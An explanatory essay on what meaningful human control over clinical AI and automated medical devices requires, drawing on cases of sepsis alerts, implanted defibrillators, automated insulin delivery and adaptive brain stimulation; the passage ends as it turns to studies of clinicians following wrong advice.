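# Human Control over AI-Driven Clinical Decisions and Its Limits

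## What meaningful human control requires in medicine

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now reads scans, warns that a patient may be deteriorating, suggests drugs and doses, runs some wearable and implanted devices, and helps insurers decide which care to pay for. Human control over these clinical decisions means that people can steer what the software brings about and can answer for the result. These people are mostly doctors and nurses, but also include patients, relatives, hospital managers and engineers. Ethicists and lawyers use the term *meaningful human control* for control that goes beyond having a person formally present.

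Patients are usually promised that the doctor can always overrule the machine. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" rule, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect anyone's care and keep final authority over them. The World Health Organization wants humans to stay "in full control" of medical decisions. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on AI and clinical care in Africa, quotes that line and takes it to mean that a practitioner can interpret, question and where necessary override an algorithm's output. Patients seem to want much the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

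Doctors also want human control, although exactly what they want is less clear. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, which was moving to a records system with built-in decision support. The physicians thought aloud while sorting thirty statements about what a hypothetical system might do in four clinical situations. Almost all of them believed that final responsibility must stay with the doctor. The researchers concluded from their remarks that the doctor should feel in charge, have a general idea of what the system is proposing, and be able to overrule it at all times. They also concluded that feeling in control mattered more to these physicians than actually having control. Many preferred a system that lets a doctor overrule it only after giving a reason. One welcomed hard blocks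 as protection against "cowboys", while another did not want the IT department blocking anything.

This was a small study at one hospital, and most participants had hardly used the software it examined. The point about perceived control is the researchers' interpretation of what participants said, not something they measured. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about doctors' reports of being in charge, which are a common kind of evidence. These reports are evidence of how the work feels, and it could feel that way whether or not an override would change anything.

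### Kinds of system and places in the loop

Whether a doctor can overrule the software depends first on how much it does before a person is involved. Software for reading prostate MRI scans shows the difference. PI-RADSAI, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, is *decision support*. It assesses a scan, and a radiologist confirms, modifies or rejects the assessment, using information about the patient that the software lacks. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of how European law treats such software, concerns a system with a "rule-out" pathway that sends uncertain scans to manual review. This implies that a scan the software confidently rules out need not reach a radiologist unless somebody asks. For those scans the system is *autonomous clinical AI*, since its decision takes effect without a clinician approving the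 case. An example from outside radiology is Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, which Yu (2026) cites in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* as a sign of where medicine is heading.

A *closed-loop device* measures the body, decides on a treatment and delivers it, then measures again. A familiar example is automated insulin delivery for diabetes, in which a sensor under the skin reads glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. In engineering, the loop is the circuit from measurement to action and back, and it is closed when it runs without a person as part of it.

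Regulators and hospitals use several terms for human oversight of AI. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until that person approves. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when needed. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice* notes a further term, *human in command*, which usually refers to deciding whether and when to use the system. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, which is an in-the-loop arrangement. This suits PI-RADSAI well, but not an insulin pump that may change its dose while the patient and everyone who treats her are asleep.

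These labels describe a person's role in the decision process, but a person can have the right role and still have no control over the decision. This concern is older than medical AI, and people first raised it about weapons.

### From weapons to hospitals

*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the term's prominence to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets once somebody has switched them on. Its premises were that letting machines apply force without any human control is legally and ethically troubling, and that some forms of human control are too limited to help. For example, a person who presses "fire"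 because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding the situation, has no substantive control over the attack.

Many states preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" to a ban because it left room for some autonomous functions, diplomats without technical training could understand it, and nobody had to define "autonomy". But when many parties can agree to a phrase, they often interpret it differently.

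The idea of meaningful human control carries over from weapons to the clinic easily enough (with "accept" in place of "fire"), but one difference affects what control has to achieve. Someone who doubts a weapon's choice of target can usually hold fire. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* that in medicine, failing to act often has severe consequences for the patient. So a stop button is seldom enough, and the person who stops the machine generally has to know what to do instead. Medicine also gives weight to what the individual patient wants.

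In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the slogan "meaningful human control" into a theory. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In that account, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that they have taken responsibility for. Fischer and Ravizza had individuals' everyday actions in mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the account to systems of people, software, rules and institutions, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

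*Tracking* requires the whole arrangement to respond reliably to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands its real capabilities and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Direct human supervision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, since a supervised system may ignore every relevant reason and an unsupervised one may follow them because somebody built it with care. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues noted that this standard is much stricter than what their physicians had in mind, because an override button on the doctor's screen guarantees neither condition.

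### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told Hart to take her straight to a room, check her vital signs and begin intravenous fluids. When he examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and the large, fast infusion in the protocol could have overloaded her with fluid. The Associated Press reports in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that he raised the concern and the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The woman got a slow infusion only after a physician who happened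 to be nearby intervened.

For tracking, the relevant medical reason was that this patient could not clear a large volume of fluid. Neither the flag nor the protocol it triggered changed in response to that fact, and the chain of command did not respond when Hart pointed it out. The physician did. Since the theory counts the staff as part of the system, one could say that the system eventually responded. But responsiveness has to be reliable, and here it depended on who was within earshot. The arrangement was therefore not under control in this sense, even though the treatment was right.

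Tracing requires that someone behind the alert or the protocol understood that the alert could go off for a patient on dialysis and accepted responsibility for what would follow. Hart understood the patient but had little say over the treatment. The condition would be met if the people who tied the alert to a fluid order had foreseen such patients and left the bedside nurse free to depart from the order. The reply Hart got suggests that nobody had made that provision, or that the ward did not know about it.

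Tracking can also fail less visibly, when software only advises. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, which gives American clinicians and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid addiction. They retell the case of a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged over a high score without letting her explain herself. The score, it later emerged, had counted medication for her pet. Her account of her own pain and history was clearly a relevant reason, but the hospital did not consider it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that where some people's testimony is given little credit, the reasons treated as relevant tend to become those of whoever is dominant. That seems right, and it points to a weakness in the theory, since tracking requires a hospital to respond to the reasons that matter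 but leaves it to work out which those are.

### What health writers mean by the term

A theory with two fairly clear conditions was therefore available from 2018. Hille and colleagues examined how writers on health had used it. They searched five databases, up to September 2021, for health-related texts containing the phrase "meaningful human control", and also searched an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. That left 42 records, all from 2016 or later. They coded each of the 168 passages containing the term for information on what control is for, who has it, when they exercise it, and who checks.

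On every point, the reviewers coded most of the 168 passages "unspecified", with totals ranging from 103 to 161. No purpose for the control was given in 124 passages, and 146 did not indicate when it should take place. Two thirds of the records gave the subject a paragraph or two. The reviewers found that the records discussing conditions for control agreed on tracking and tracing as the core, but these appeared in only 8 of the 42 records.

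The result is striking, but it shows only that the term is used loosely. The search was limited to texts that use the exact phrase, so it would have missed a careful study of overrides that used "oversight" or "supervision" instead. The search also ended before chatbots and other generative systems had spread through clinics.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing the subject by whether people enable, exercise or evaluate control. Designers above all enable it, along with legislators and researchers. The texts they reviewed name clinicians far more often than anyone else as the people who exercise it, and patients appear in that role in five passages. Almost no text specifies who should evaluate whether there was any control. The reviewers also warn of a "labelling gap", in which a hospital or manufacturer treats the label "under meaningful human control" as if it settled whether using the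 system is right, even though a clinic could control a tool well and still be wrong to use it.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that this division does not specify when control is secured. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to close a similar gap for engineers by turning the philosophy into four properties they can build towards. A shorter and more practical list for bedside clinicians has since appeared.

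### Four conditions

Oversight of medical AI depends on "epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness", according to Yu's article, which cites a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. According to *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a notice from Duke Health, which collaborated on the commentary, this means a clinician needs enough understanding of the system to judge its output, the time and attention to do so, the authority to decide otherwise, and an effective way to intervene.

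The list has a more abstract predecessor in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that anyone overseeing an AI system needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions in order to reduce risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. Knowledge matches the ability to judge in the medical list. Causal power covers both authority and a working means, which the medical list sensibly separates because a hospital can grant one without the other. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which may be beyond a normal person whose job is to watch a fleet of machines that almost never go wrong. Fitting intentions have no counterpart in the medical list, perhaps because clinicians are assumed to want to help.

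Hart's case shows what each condition does. If he had only been reading the flag and the blood pressure from a screen in another room, he could not have judged the decision. He would not have seen the catheter or had any reason to object, and the protocol would have run its course with a nurse formally involved. If he had examined the patient but had three others waiting and only a minute to start fluids, he would have found the catheter after much of the infusion was in. What Hart actually lacked was authority. He had the right answer in time and told his superior, but it changed nothing. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for situations where people only seem able to influence what happens, such as when a stop button is broken or a workplace disregards the person's actions by default. The means of intervening was present, since anyone can turn down a drip. If the alert had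 started a pump directly, with no control at the bedside to slow it, the physician's order would have been correct, but it would have had no effect until somebody found out how to carry it out.

All the conditions were met that day, but no one person met them all. Hart could judge and the physician had the authority, so they had control only because they came together before the fluid went in. A hospital that checks whether its staff as a whole have knowledge, time, authority and means could find all four and still fail the next such patient.

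Clinicians may also have formal authority that they cannot use without risk. A doctor is allowed to prescribe an opioid despite a high NarxCare score, but according to the legal scholarship that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, doing so exposes the doctor to liability and possibly to the loss of the right to practise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) includes both the clinician's retained authority and a prohibition of "forced automation" among its requirements for meaningful control. *Beyond Automation* calls for independence as well as competence. These may be extra conditions, or they may only spell out that meaningful authority includes the freedom to disagree without being punished.

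The four conditions come from a commentary, not from experiments, and the case for them is that removing any one visibly breaks the override. Experiments on automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence) are relevant to whether all four together are enough. Some writers doubt that ordinary clinical work can meet the conditions at all. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*) that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning algorithmic outputs, so that the human in the loop serves mainly as "symbolic reassurance".

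### What "always" could mean

The word "always" is also vague in the promise that a human can always overrule medical AI. It could mean at least three things, some much harder to guarantee than others.

Meaningful human control may mean control in every case, at the moment of action. Patients probably understand it this way, and so does the World Medical Association's rule, which requires a physician to review "all AI outputs" beforehand. Under this reading, somebody must meet the four conditions afresh for each scan, dose and alert. Decision support at least allows for this. Autonomous software removes case-by-case approval by design, and a closed-loop device acts without it many times an hour.

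The promise that people stay in control of medical AI may mean that they control every type of system. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* considers this claim as an objection to its argument. The objection is that the clinician or the patient, or the family where they decide together, can surely say no. The article replies that machines already do delicate work without human interference, and cites a Johns Hopkins University robot that performed keyhole surgery on a pig's soft tissue. This is a weak counterexample, because the patient was a pig and a robot that stitches by itself may still have a person beside it ready to switch it off. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as control. If being able to refuse the device or turn it off is enough, people control almost every type of system. If control has to extend to the particular decision,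 they lack it over some types, and one such type is enough to make the general promise false.

Human control may also mean control by someone at some stage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In system oversight, a developer watches results over many patients and retrains the software when its performance drifts. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer uses patients' reports to insist on such retraining. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) similarly describes design, governance and learning loops in addition to the clinical one. A doctor who sets a device's targets and dose ceilings in advance also exercises control, and for closed-loop devices this may be the most important kind.

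This last reading is the easiest to satisfy and the easiest to abuse. Retraining the software next month does not help the patient whose case it got wrong today. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, which can happen at many points in a long chain of overseers. Even the tracing condition, which requires only that someone understands and accepts responsibility, is stricter in the clinic. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio hold that tracing responsibility back to, say, the lawmakers behind a system is not enough, and that physicians in particular must have control.

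The World Medical Association's statement uses more than one of these readings. Its definition requires a physician to review every output before it affects care. Its preamble allows that AI may perform independently in specific, well-defined tasks, "but always under human accountability". A hospital could therefore follow the preamble while routinely failing to meet the definition.

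## Devices that treat before anyone can intervene

An implanted defibrillator cannot satisfy the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule because no physician has time to review its decision before it treats the patient. The device sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart. It detects dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and stops them with rapid pacing or an electric shock. The most dangerous of these rhythms is ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. The patient loses consciousness within about ten seconds and usually dies within minutes unless something restores a normal rhythm.

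Automated insulin delivery systems and adaptive brain stimulators are also closed-loop devices. The stimulators deliver current through electrodes deep in the brain and adjust it in response to brain activity.

| | Implanted defibrillator | Automated insulin delivery | Adaptive brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | The timing and shape of each heartbeat | Glucose under the skin | Electrical activity in the brain |
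| What determines treatment | Counts of fast beats, plus checks on their pattern | A forecast of glucose, compared with a target | A brain signal linked to symptoms |
| What it delivers | Pacing, then shocks | More, less or no background insulin | Stronger or weaker stimulation |
| How fast it acts | Seconds | Minutes, with effects lasting hours | Seconds |
| Who can stop it | A clinician with a programmer, or for a while anyone with a suitable magnet | The user, for insulin not yet delivered | The patient, by switching to steady stimulation or off |

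None of the three devices depends on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026) describe defibrillators' method of telling heart rhythms apart as rule-based. Experts write the logic beforehand, new data do not change it, and the same input always gives the same output. (The review is inconsistent about whether this counts as AI, since it first excludes rule-based algorithms and later lists them among AI's foundational methods.) The insulin app discussed below forecasts glucose with set formulas, and an adaptive stimulator can run on a simple threshold for the strength of one brain rhythm, although researchers also use machine learning to look for the right signal.

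The rule-based implantable defibrillator remains the best-documented case of a machine that treats patients by itself. Surgeons implanted the first one in a patient in 1980. The device stores the heart's electrical trace from each episode, so a cardiologist can review a wrong shock beat by beat. Researchers have run randomised trials of different settings, and hospital records show which patients died with the shock function still on.

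A defibrillator that follows fixed rules is probably easier to control than one that uses a learned model. A clinician can read the rules before the device acts, but Ramanathan and Trayanova point out that the features behind a deep-learning model's output often correspond to nothing a doctor can see on the trace. Any difficulties in controlling the rule-based device will therefore probably remain when a learned model replaces the rules.

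### Twenty seconds to a shock

A clinician programs a defibrillator with heart-rate zones. Ersoysal, Avcı and colleagues (2026), in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, give the settings their Turkish hospital uses for patients who have heart failure but no previous dangerous rhythm. Between 170 and 200 beats a minute, the device only records. Above 200, it starts treatment once 30 of the last 40 intervals between beats are shorter than 300 milliseconds. Thirty such intervals take about nine seconds. The device first tries to end the arrhythmia painlessly with two short bursts of pacing, slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm. If they fail, it delivers up to five full-energy shocks. Above 250, it starts pacing after only 2.5 seconds, while it charges for a shock.

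*Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually precise record of a Dutch case in which a 64-year-old man's implanted defibrillator fired while he was cycling alone. He was in a study of a wristband that recorded his pulse and movement, so the researchers could compare its data with the trace stored in the defibrillator. The defibrillator first delivered one burst of pacing, after which his heart rhythm accelerated into fibrillation. It then charged for nine seconds and delivered a 40-joule shock.

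| Time after the wristband lost his pulse | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 seconds | He falls from the bicycle, unconscious |
| About 10 seconds | The defibrillator begins to charge |
| About 20 seconds | Shock |
| About 30 seconds | His pulse begins to return |
| About 40 seconds | He moves |

The later times are estimates calculated from the figures in Edgar and colleagues' report. They report that he lay still for about 30 seconds, that his pulse began to return 10 seconds after the shock, and that he moved 20 seconds after it. By these estimates, the charging began at about the moment he hit the ground. He could not have agreed to the shock or refused it, and no one was with him. He regained consciousness and went home by himself.

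Defibrillators that lie entirely outside the heart and blood vessels work on a similar timescale. In *Post-induction residual time*, Lopez, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) studied ten patients with such devices and reported one test episode that lasted 21.6 seconds. Spontaneous episodes were on average about three seconds shorter than the ones doctors induced for testing.

### When the shock is a mistake

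An implanted defibrillator delivers an inappropriate shock when the patient's heart rhythm does not require one. Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, describe three groups of causes: the device may mistake a fast rhythm from the upper chambers for a ventricular one, count parts of a single heartbeat as several beats, or pick up electrical noise from a damaged wire or from muscle. They put the average rate at 1.73% of patients a year for devices with a wire in the heart and 2.6% for those placed under the skin. They think these figures are probably too low, since patients in trials get better care and wires fail more often as they age.

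Evertz, Trucco and colleagues (2013), in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks*, reconstructed two cases interval by interval. The first was a 62-year-old man with permanent atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers beat irregularly all the time. When his ventricles suddenly sped up, his defibrillator counted twelve short intervals in a little over three seconds, classified the rhythm as ventricular fibrillation and began to charge. About five beats later the fast rhythm stopped by itself. The device could still have cancelled the shock, but only after counting five intervals as normal. Because his usual heartbeat was irregular and rather quick, only four qualified before charging finished, and the device delivered a 36-joule shock.

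The other patient, a 40-year-old woman, had a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, which her device correctly left alone for 127 seconds. Then her heart rate rose into the fibrillation zone and the device charged. The rate soon fell again, but not below 120 beats a minute, so the device counted no beat as normal and did not cancel the shock. This kept happening until she had received six shocks and the device had none left. The episode lasted 355 seconds, which is long enough for someone with the right equipment to step in, but patients seldom have that equipment beside them.

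Both patients had a "monitoring zone", a range of heart rates that clinicians had set so that the device would record slower arrhythmias without treating them. In this model, beats in the monitoring zone did not count as normal when the device checked whether to call off a shock. Clinicians had the authority and the means to choose the setting, but they did not understand what it did. The tracing condition requires someone in the system to have that understanding. The manufacturer changed the logic in later models.

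### Control through the settings

Evertz and colleagues' remedies were all programming changes: drop the monitoring zone, raise the rate that counts as fibrillation, require more fast beats before charging, or cancel after three normal beats instead of five. The last would have prevented the first patient's shock. Each change slightly raises the risk of leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated. Since no one can weigh those risks during the episode, a clinician has to weigh them beforehand and set the device's limits accordingly.

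*Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes the design of MADIT-RIT, a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three kinds of defibrillator programming. In one group, the device treated only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, after a 2.5-second delay. In another, it waited 60 seconds before treating rates of 170 to 199 and 12 seconds before treating rates of 200 to 249. The third group had conventional settings. Treating only high heart rates cut inappropriate shocks to about a fifth of the rate under conventional settings, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, add that it came with 55% fewer deaths. They cite other trials with similar results and conclude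 that many fast ventricular rhythms end by themselves if the device waits.

It is less clear why fewer patients died. Older studies linked inappropriate shocks to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality, which suggested that the shocks themselves did harm. But a later analysis of five trials, which Leong and colleagues report, found no independent link between inappropriate shocks and death. Risk was highest in patients whose shocks were appropriate, perhaps because their hearts were sicker. There is a case for cautious settings either way, because the shocks are painful and frightening even if they don't shorten life.

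*Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, reports that 22% of patients had inappropriate shocks, partly because a child's heart can race during ordinary exercise. These shocks quickly became less common after clinicians raised the rate thresholds and lengthened the detection times in 2013 and 2014, with no loss of sensitivity to life-threatening rhythms. New hardware can bring the problem back. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports a 7.1% inappropriate-shock rate in the first year of use for a device whose wire lies outside the heart, behind the breastbone, even with an added algorithm meant to reduce such errors.

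Limits set in advance can also cause a defibrillator to miss fibrillation, which sometimes gives a weak, erratic signal that never meets the programmed criteria. Leong and colleagues cite an autopsy study that attributed 6.4% of deaths among people with defibrillators to a failure to treat fibrillation. A cardiologist who picks cautious settings controls the balance between the two kinds of error across many episodes, but has no control over the single episode in which the rule is wrong.

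### A button for the patient

The patient's lack of a veto is partly a design choice, since defibrillator vests worn outside the body do allow one. Doctors prescribe these vests for people whose risk may be temporary. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* describes how the most common model works. The vest takes five to six seconds to recognise a dangerous rhythm and ten more to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders for at least 30 seconds. The patient can prevent the shock by pressing the response buttons, because someone who can press them still has blood reaching the brain.

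In a European registry of 781 patients that De Sensi and colleagues discuss, 22 patients used the buttons to withhold 47 impending treatments. About half of the episodes were false alarms from the upper chambers of the heart. The other 24 were sustained ventricular rhythms, in 12 patients who stayed conscious long enough to call off the shock. De Sensi and colleagues note that a registry cannot show what would have happened to those rhythms if the patients had not intervened.

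The veto delays treatment for patients who cannot use it. If the steps run one after another, the vest delivers its shock after roughly 45 seconds, compared with about 20 for the Dutch cyclist. Edgar and colleagues put the loss in survival chances at 5 to 10% for every minute without help, so an extra 25 seconds would reduce them by a few per cent. This is a rough calculation based on arrests of a different kind, but it shows that a right to intervene can lead to deaths, and that the people who die may not be those who benefit from the right.

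Patients with an implanted defibrillator have no such button. Holding a strong magnet over the device stops it detecting and treating fast rhythms, but its pacing for slow rhythms continues. Emergency staff may do this once they have confirmed that a patient is stable, according to *Management of hemodynamically stable wide QRS complex tachycardia*. Treatment resumes soon after someone removes the magnet, and clinicians can program some devices to ignore magnets, according to *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. The only lasting way to stop the shocks is to switch the function off with the manufacturer's programming equipment.

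### Shocks at the end of life

Patients with defibrillators often reach a point where they no longer want shocks. Most die of something a shock cannot cure, such as heart failure or cancer, and a dying heart may go into the rhythms that trigger the device. Expert guidance from 2010 advises doctors to discuss deactivation early and to switch off the shock function in good time.

*Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova et al., 2026) reviewed records from a hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands, for 1,606 patients with implanted defibrillators who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had switched off the shock function before death in 671 of them (42%). They did so on the last day of life in a third of those 671 cases, and more than a month before death in only about a quarter. The yearly share of patients whose shock function was switched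 off rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but almost all of the increase came before 2015.

The 42% figure makes practice look somewhat worse than it was. It includes 162 patients who died suddenly or from a rhythm disturbance, most of whom had no last phase of life in which to plan, and 157 whose cause of death the researchers could not establish. Without those two groups, the share is still only half (641 of 1,287). Some of the other half may have wanted to keep the device on. Others probably never discussed it, although 173 patients had their device replaced in the last year of life, which would have been a natural time to ask whether they still wanted it to shock them.

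Hospitals do not routinely read out a defibrillator after death, so the Leiden records are a poor guide to how many patients received shocks while dying. A smaller study with better information on this, *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020), examined the notes and device data of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure at a Tokyo hospital. Of the 39 who had a do-not-resuscitate order, 27 still had an active defibrillator when they died. Five patients received shocks after the decision not to resuscitate. Another, who had chosen deactivation, received a shock just before staff deactivated the device and died three hours later.

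A do-not-resuscitate order instructs staff but does not change the defibrillator's settings, which a clinician chose, perhaps years earlier, to keep the patient alive. The device therefore attempted resuscitation even though the patient's decision was valid and staff respected it. In 23 of the 27 cases, the notes on the order contained no discussion of the defibrillator. Nakazawa and colleagues suggest that some staff did not realise the order ought to cover the device, or expected no shocks because there had been none for months. They also note that Japan had no national guidelines on such orders. The study covered few patients, all with end-stage heart failure, at one hospital.

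Somebody has to raise the subject of deactivation while the patient can still answer. The procedure itself is seldom the obstacle, since it needs no operation, and neither is a lack of time to plan, since the median Tokyo patient had lived with the device for almost six years. In Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues' *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* (2020), Dutch clinicians blamed missed conversations on short consultations, uncertainty about who was responsible, and fear of taking away hope. Some patients do not know that deactivation is possible. One man in the focus groups for *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* (2019) had thought that the device made him unable to die.

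Training seems to help. The Dutch clinicians' article cites a British hospital that briefed its departments, put up posters and gave ward staff checklists. Deactivation rose from zero to 54%, and none of the 13 patients studied had a painful shock in the last month of life. The results are encouraging, but such a small sample is only weak evidence.

### Insulin that nobody can take back

Automated insulin delivery leaves more time to intervene, but its effects last longer. Tidepool Loop, a prescription app for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over, connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. According to the American College of Physicians article *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing*, the app automatically increases, decreases or suspends background insulin based on current and predicted glucose. If it predicts that glucose will rise above a threshold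 the user has chosen, it can also recommend a correction dose, which it delivers only after the user confirms. The user therefore supervises background insulin (human on the loop) but must approve each recommended correction (human in the loop).

The user can stop the pump at any time, but insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood and lowering glucose for hours. If someone confirms a correction dose and then decides to go for a long run, which also lowers glucose, stopping the pump will not remove the dose, and the remedy is to eat or drink something sugary. A useful intervention therefore has to come before the glucose reading looks alarming. Much of the benefit of automation comes from forecasting glucose, which lets the software cut insulin before glucose has fallen.

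All of this depends on an accurate glucose reading, and the user and the software both rely on the same sensor. In November 2025 the sensor's maker, Abbott, began recalling certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read lower than the true glucose level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026.

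The FDA notice describes wrong treatment decisions by people, not errors by automated pumps. Someone who sees a falsely low number may eat carbohydrates they do not need, or skip or delay insulin they do need. These users had every formal kind of control, since they could judge, they had time, no one overruled them, and their actions took effect. But the number was wrong, so acting on it sensibly made their condition worse. The figures are counts of reports, so they do not prove that the sensor caused each injury or show how common the error was.

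An automated pump fed by such a sensor would presumably make the same mistake and cut insulin when the body needed more. A stop button would not help, because stopping the pump would leave a patient who already had too little insulin with even less. The FDA advised users to check with a fingerstick blood test whenever the reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. The test gives them a second, independent source of evidence, as the dialysis catheter did for the nurse in Nevada. But it works only if something prompts the user to doubt the reading, and people wear these sensors largely to avoid fingersticks.

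### Stimulation the patient may not notice

Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers a steady current through implanted electrodes, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Clinicians adjust the settings at appointments. An adaptive system also records brain activity and adjusts the current itself, moment to moment, when it detects a signal linked to symptoms. This is meant to avoid both overtreatment and the long wait for the next appointment.

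Patients in adaptive trials keep some direct control. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020), one researcher said that patients have a controller and can switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any point. Another described devices that patients could turn on or off but not adjust. These controls give patients a better way to stop the device than any implanted defibrillator does. Patients who can switch to conventional, steady stimulation can also stop the automation without losing the treatment.

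Knowing when to use it is difficult. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive stimulation, for conditions that included Parkinson's disease, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation were raised by 57%, and concerns about automatic adjustment and device programming by 65%. Several worried that a patient might not notice an unsuitable change. One imagined a device for obsessive-compulsive disorder that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for the start of a manic state and reduces stimulation, so that the symptoms return. A patient who felt low the next day would have no obvious way to tell whether the cause was the device, the illness or the end of the celebration.

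Devices that treat mood raise a problem that glucose devices do not, because they act on the brain, which the patient also uses to judge the treatment. Overstimulating some brain regions can produce elation and risk-taking, and a person in that state may see nothing wrong. Partly for this reason, some researchers were reluctant to give much control to patients whose electrodes stimulate the brain's reward circuit, fearing that they would turn the current up. Others worried about clinicians having too much control, for instance through a button for changing a patient's stimulation remotely. One researcher suggested that the device should alert patients when it detects symptoms and is about to adjust, so that they could override it. These are concerns researchers had in 2020, not data on how often such problems occurred.

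Patients may want something different, and the best evidence comes from conventional deep brain stimulation. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery to six months after it. Over that time, patients' wish to control the stimulator fell, contrary to the researchers' expectation that it would grow, while their sense of control over their lives rose. Among those with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 54% before surgery to 77% six months after. The wish to control the stimulator tended to fall more in patients whose sense of control over life grew more, although the link was modest and the study cannot show whether either change caused the other.

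These patients were content to leave the programming to experts, and people who can walk and dress more easily may reasonably care little about who sets the voltage. But the patients had met the clinical team that controlled the settings, many said they trusted it, and the settings did not change between visits. Adaptive stimulation changes the settings when no clinician is present, so the patients' contentment may not extend to it.

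## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

When software only recommends a treatment, a clinician is there for each decision and can refuse. This protects the patient from a bad recommendation only if the clinician realises that it is bad. The ability to judge the output is one of the four conditions of control. Researchers have tested it by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

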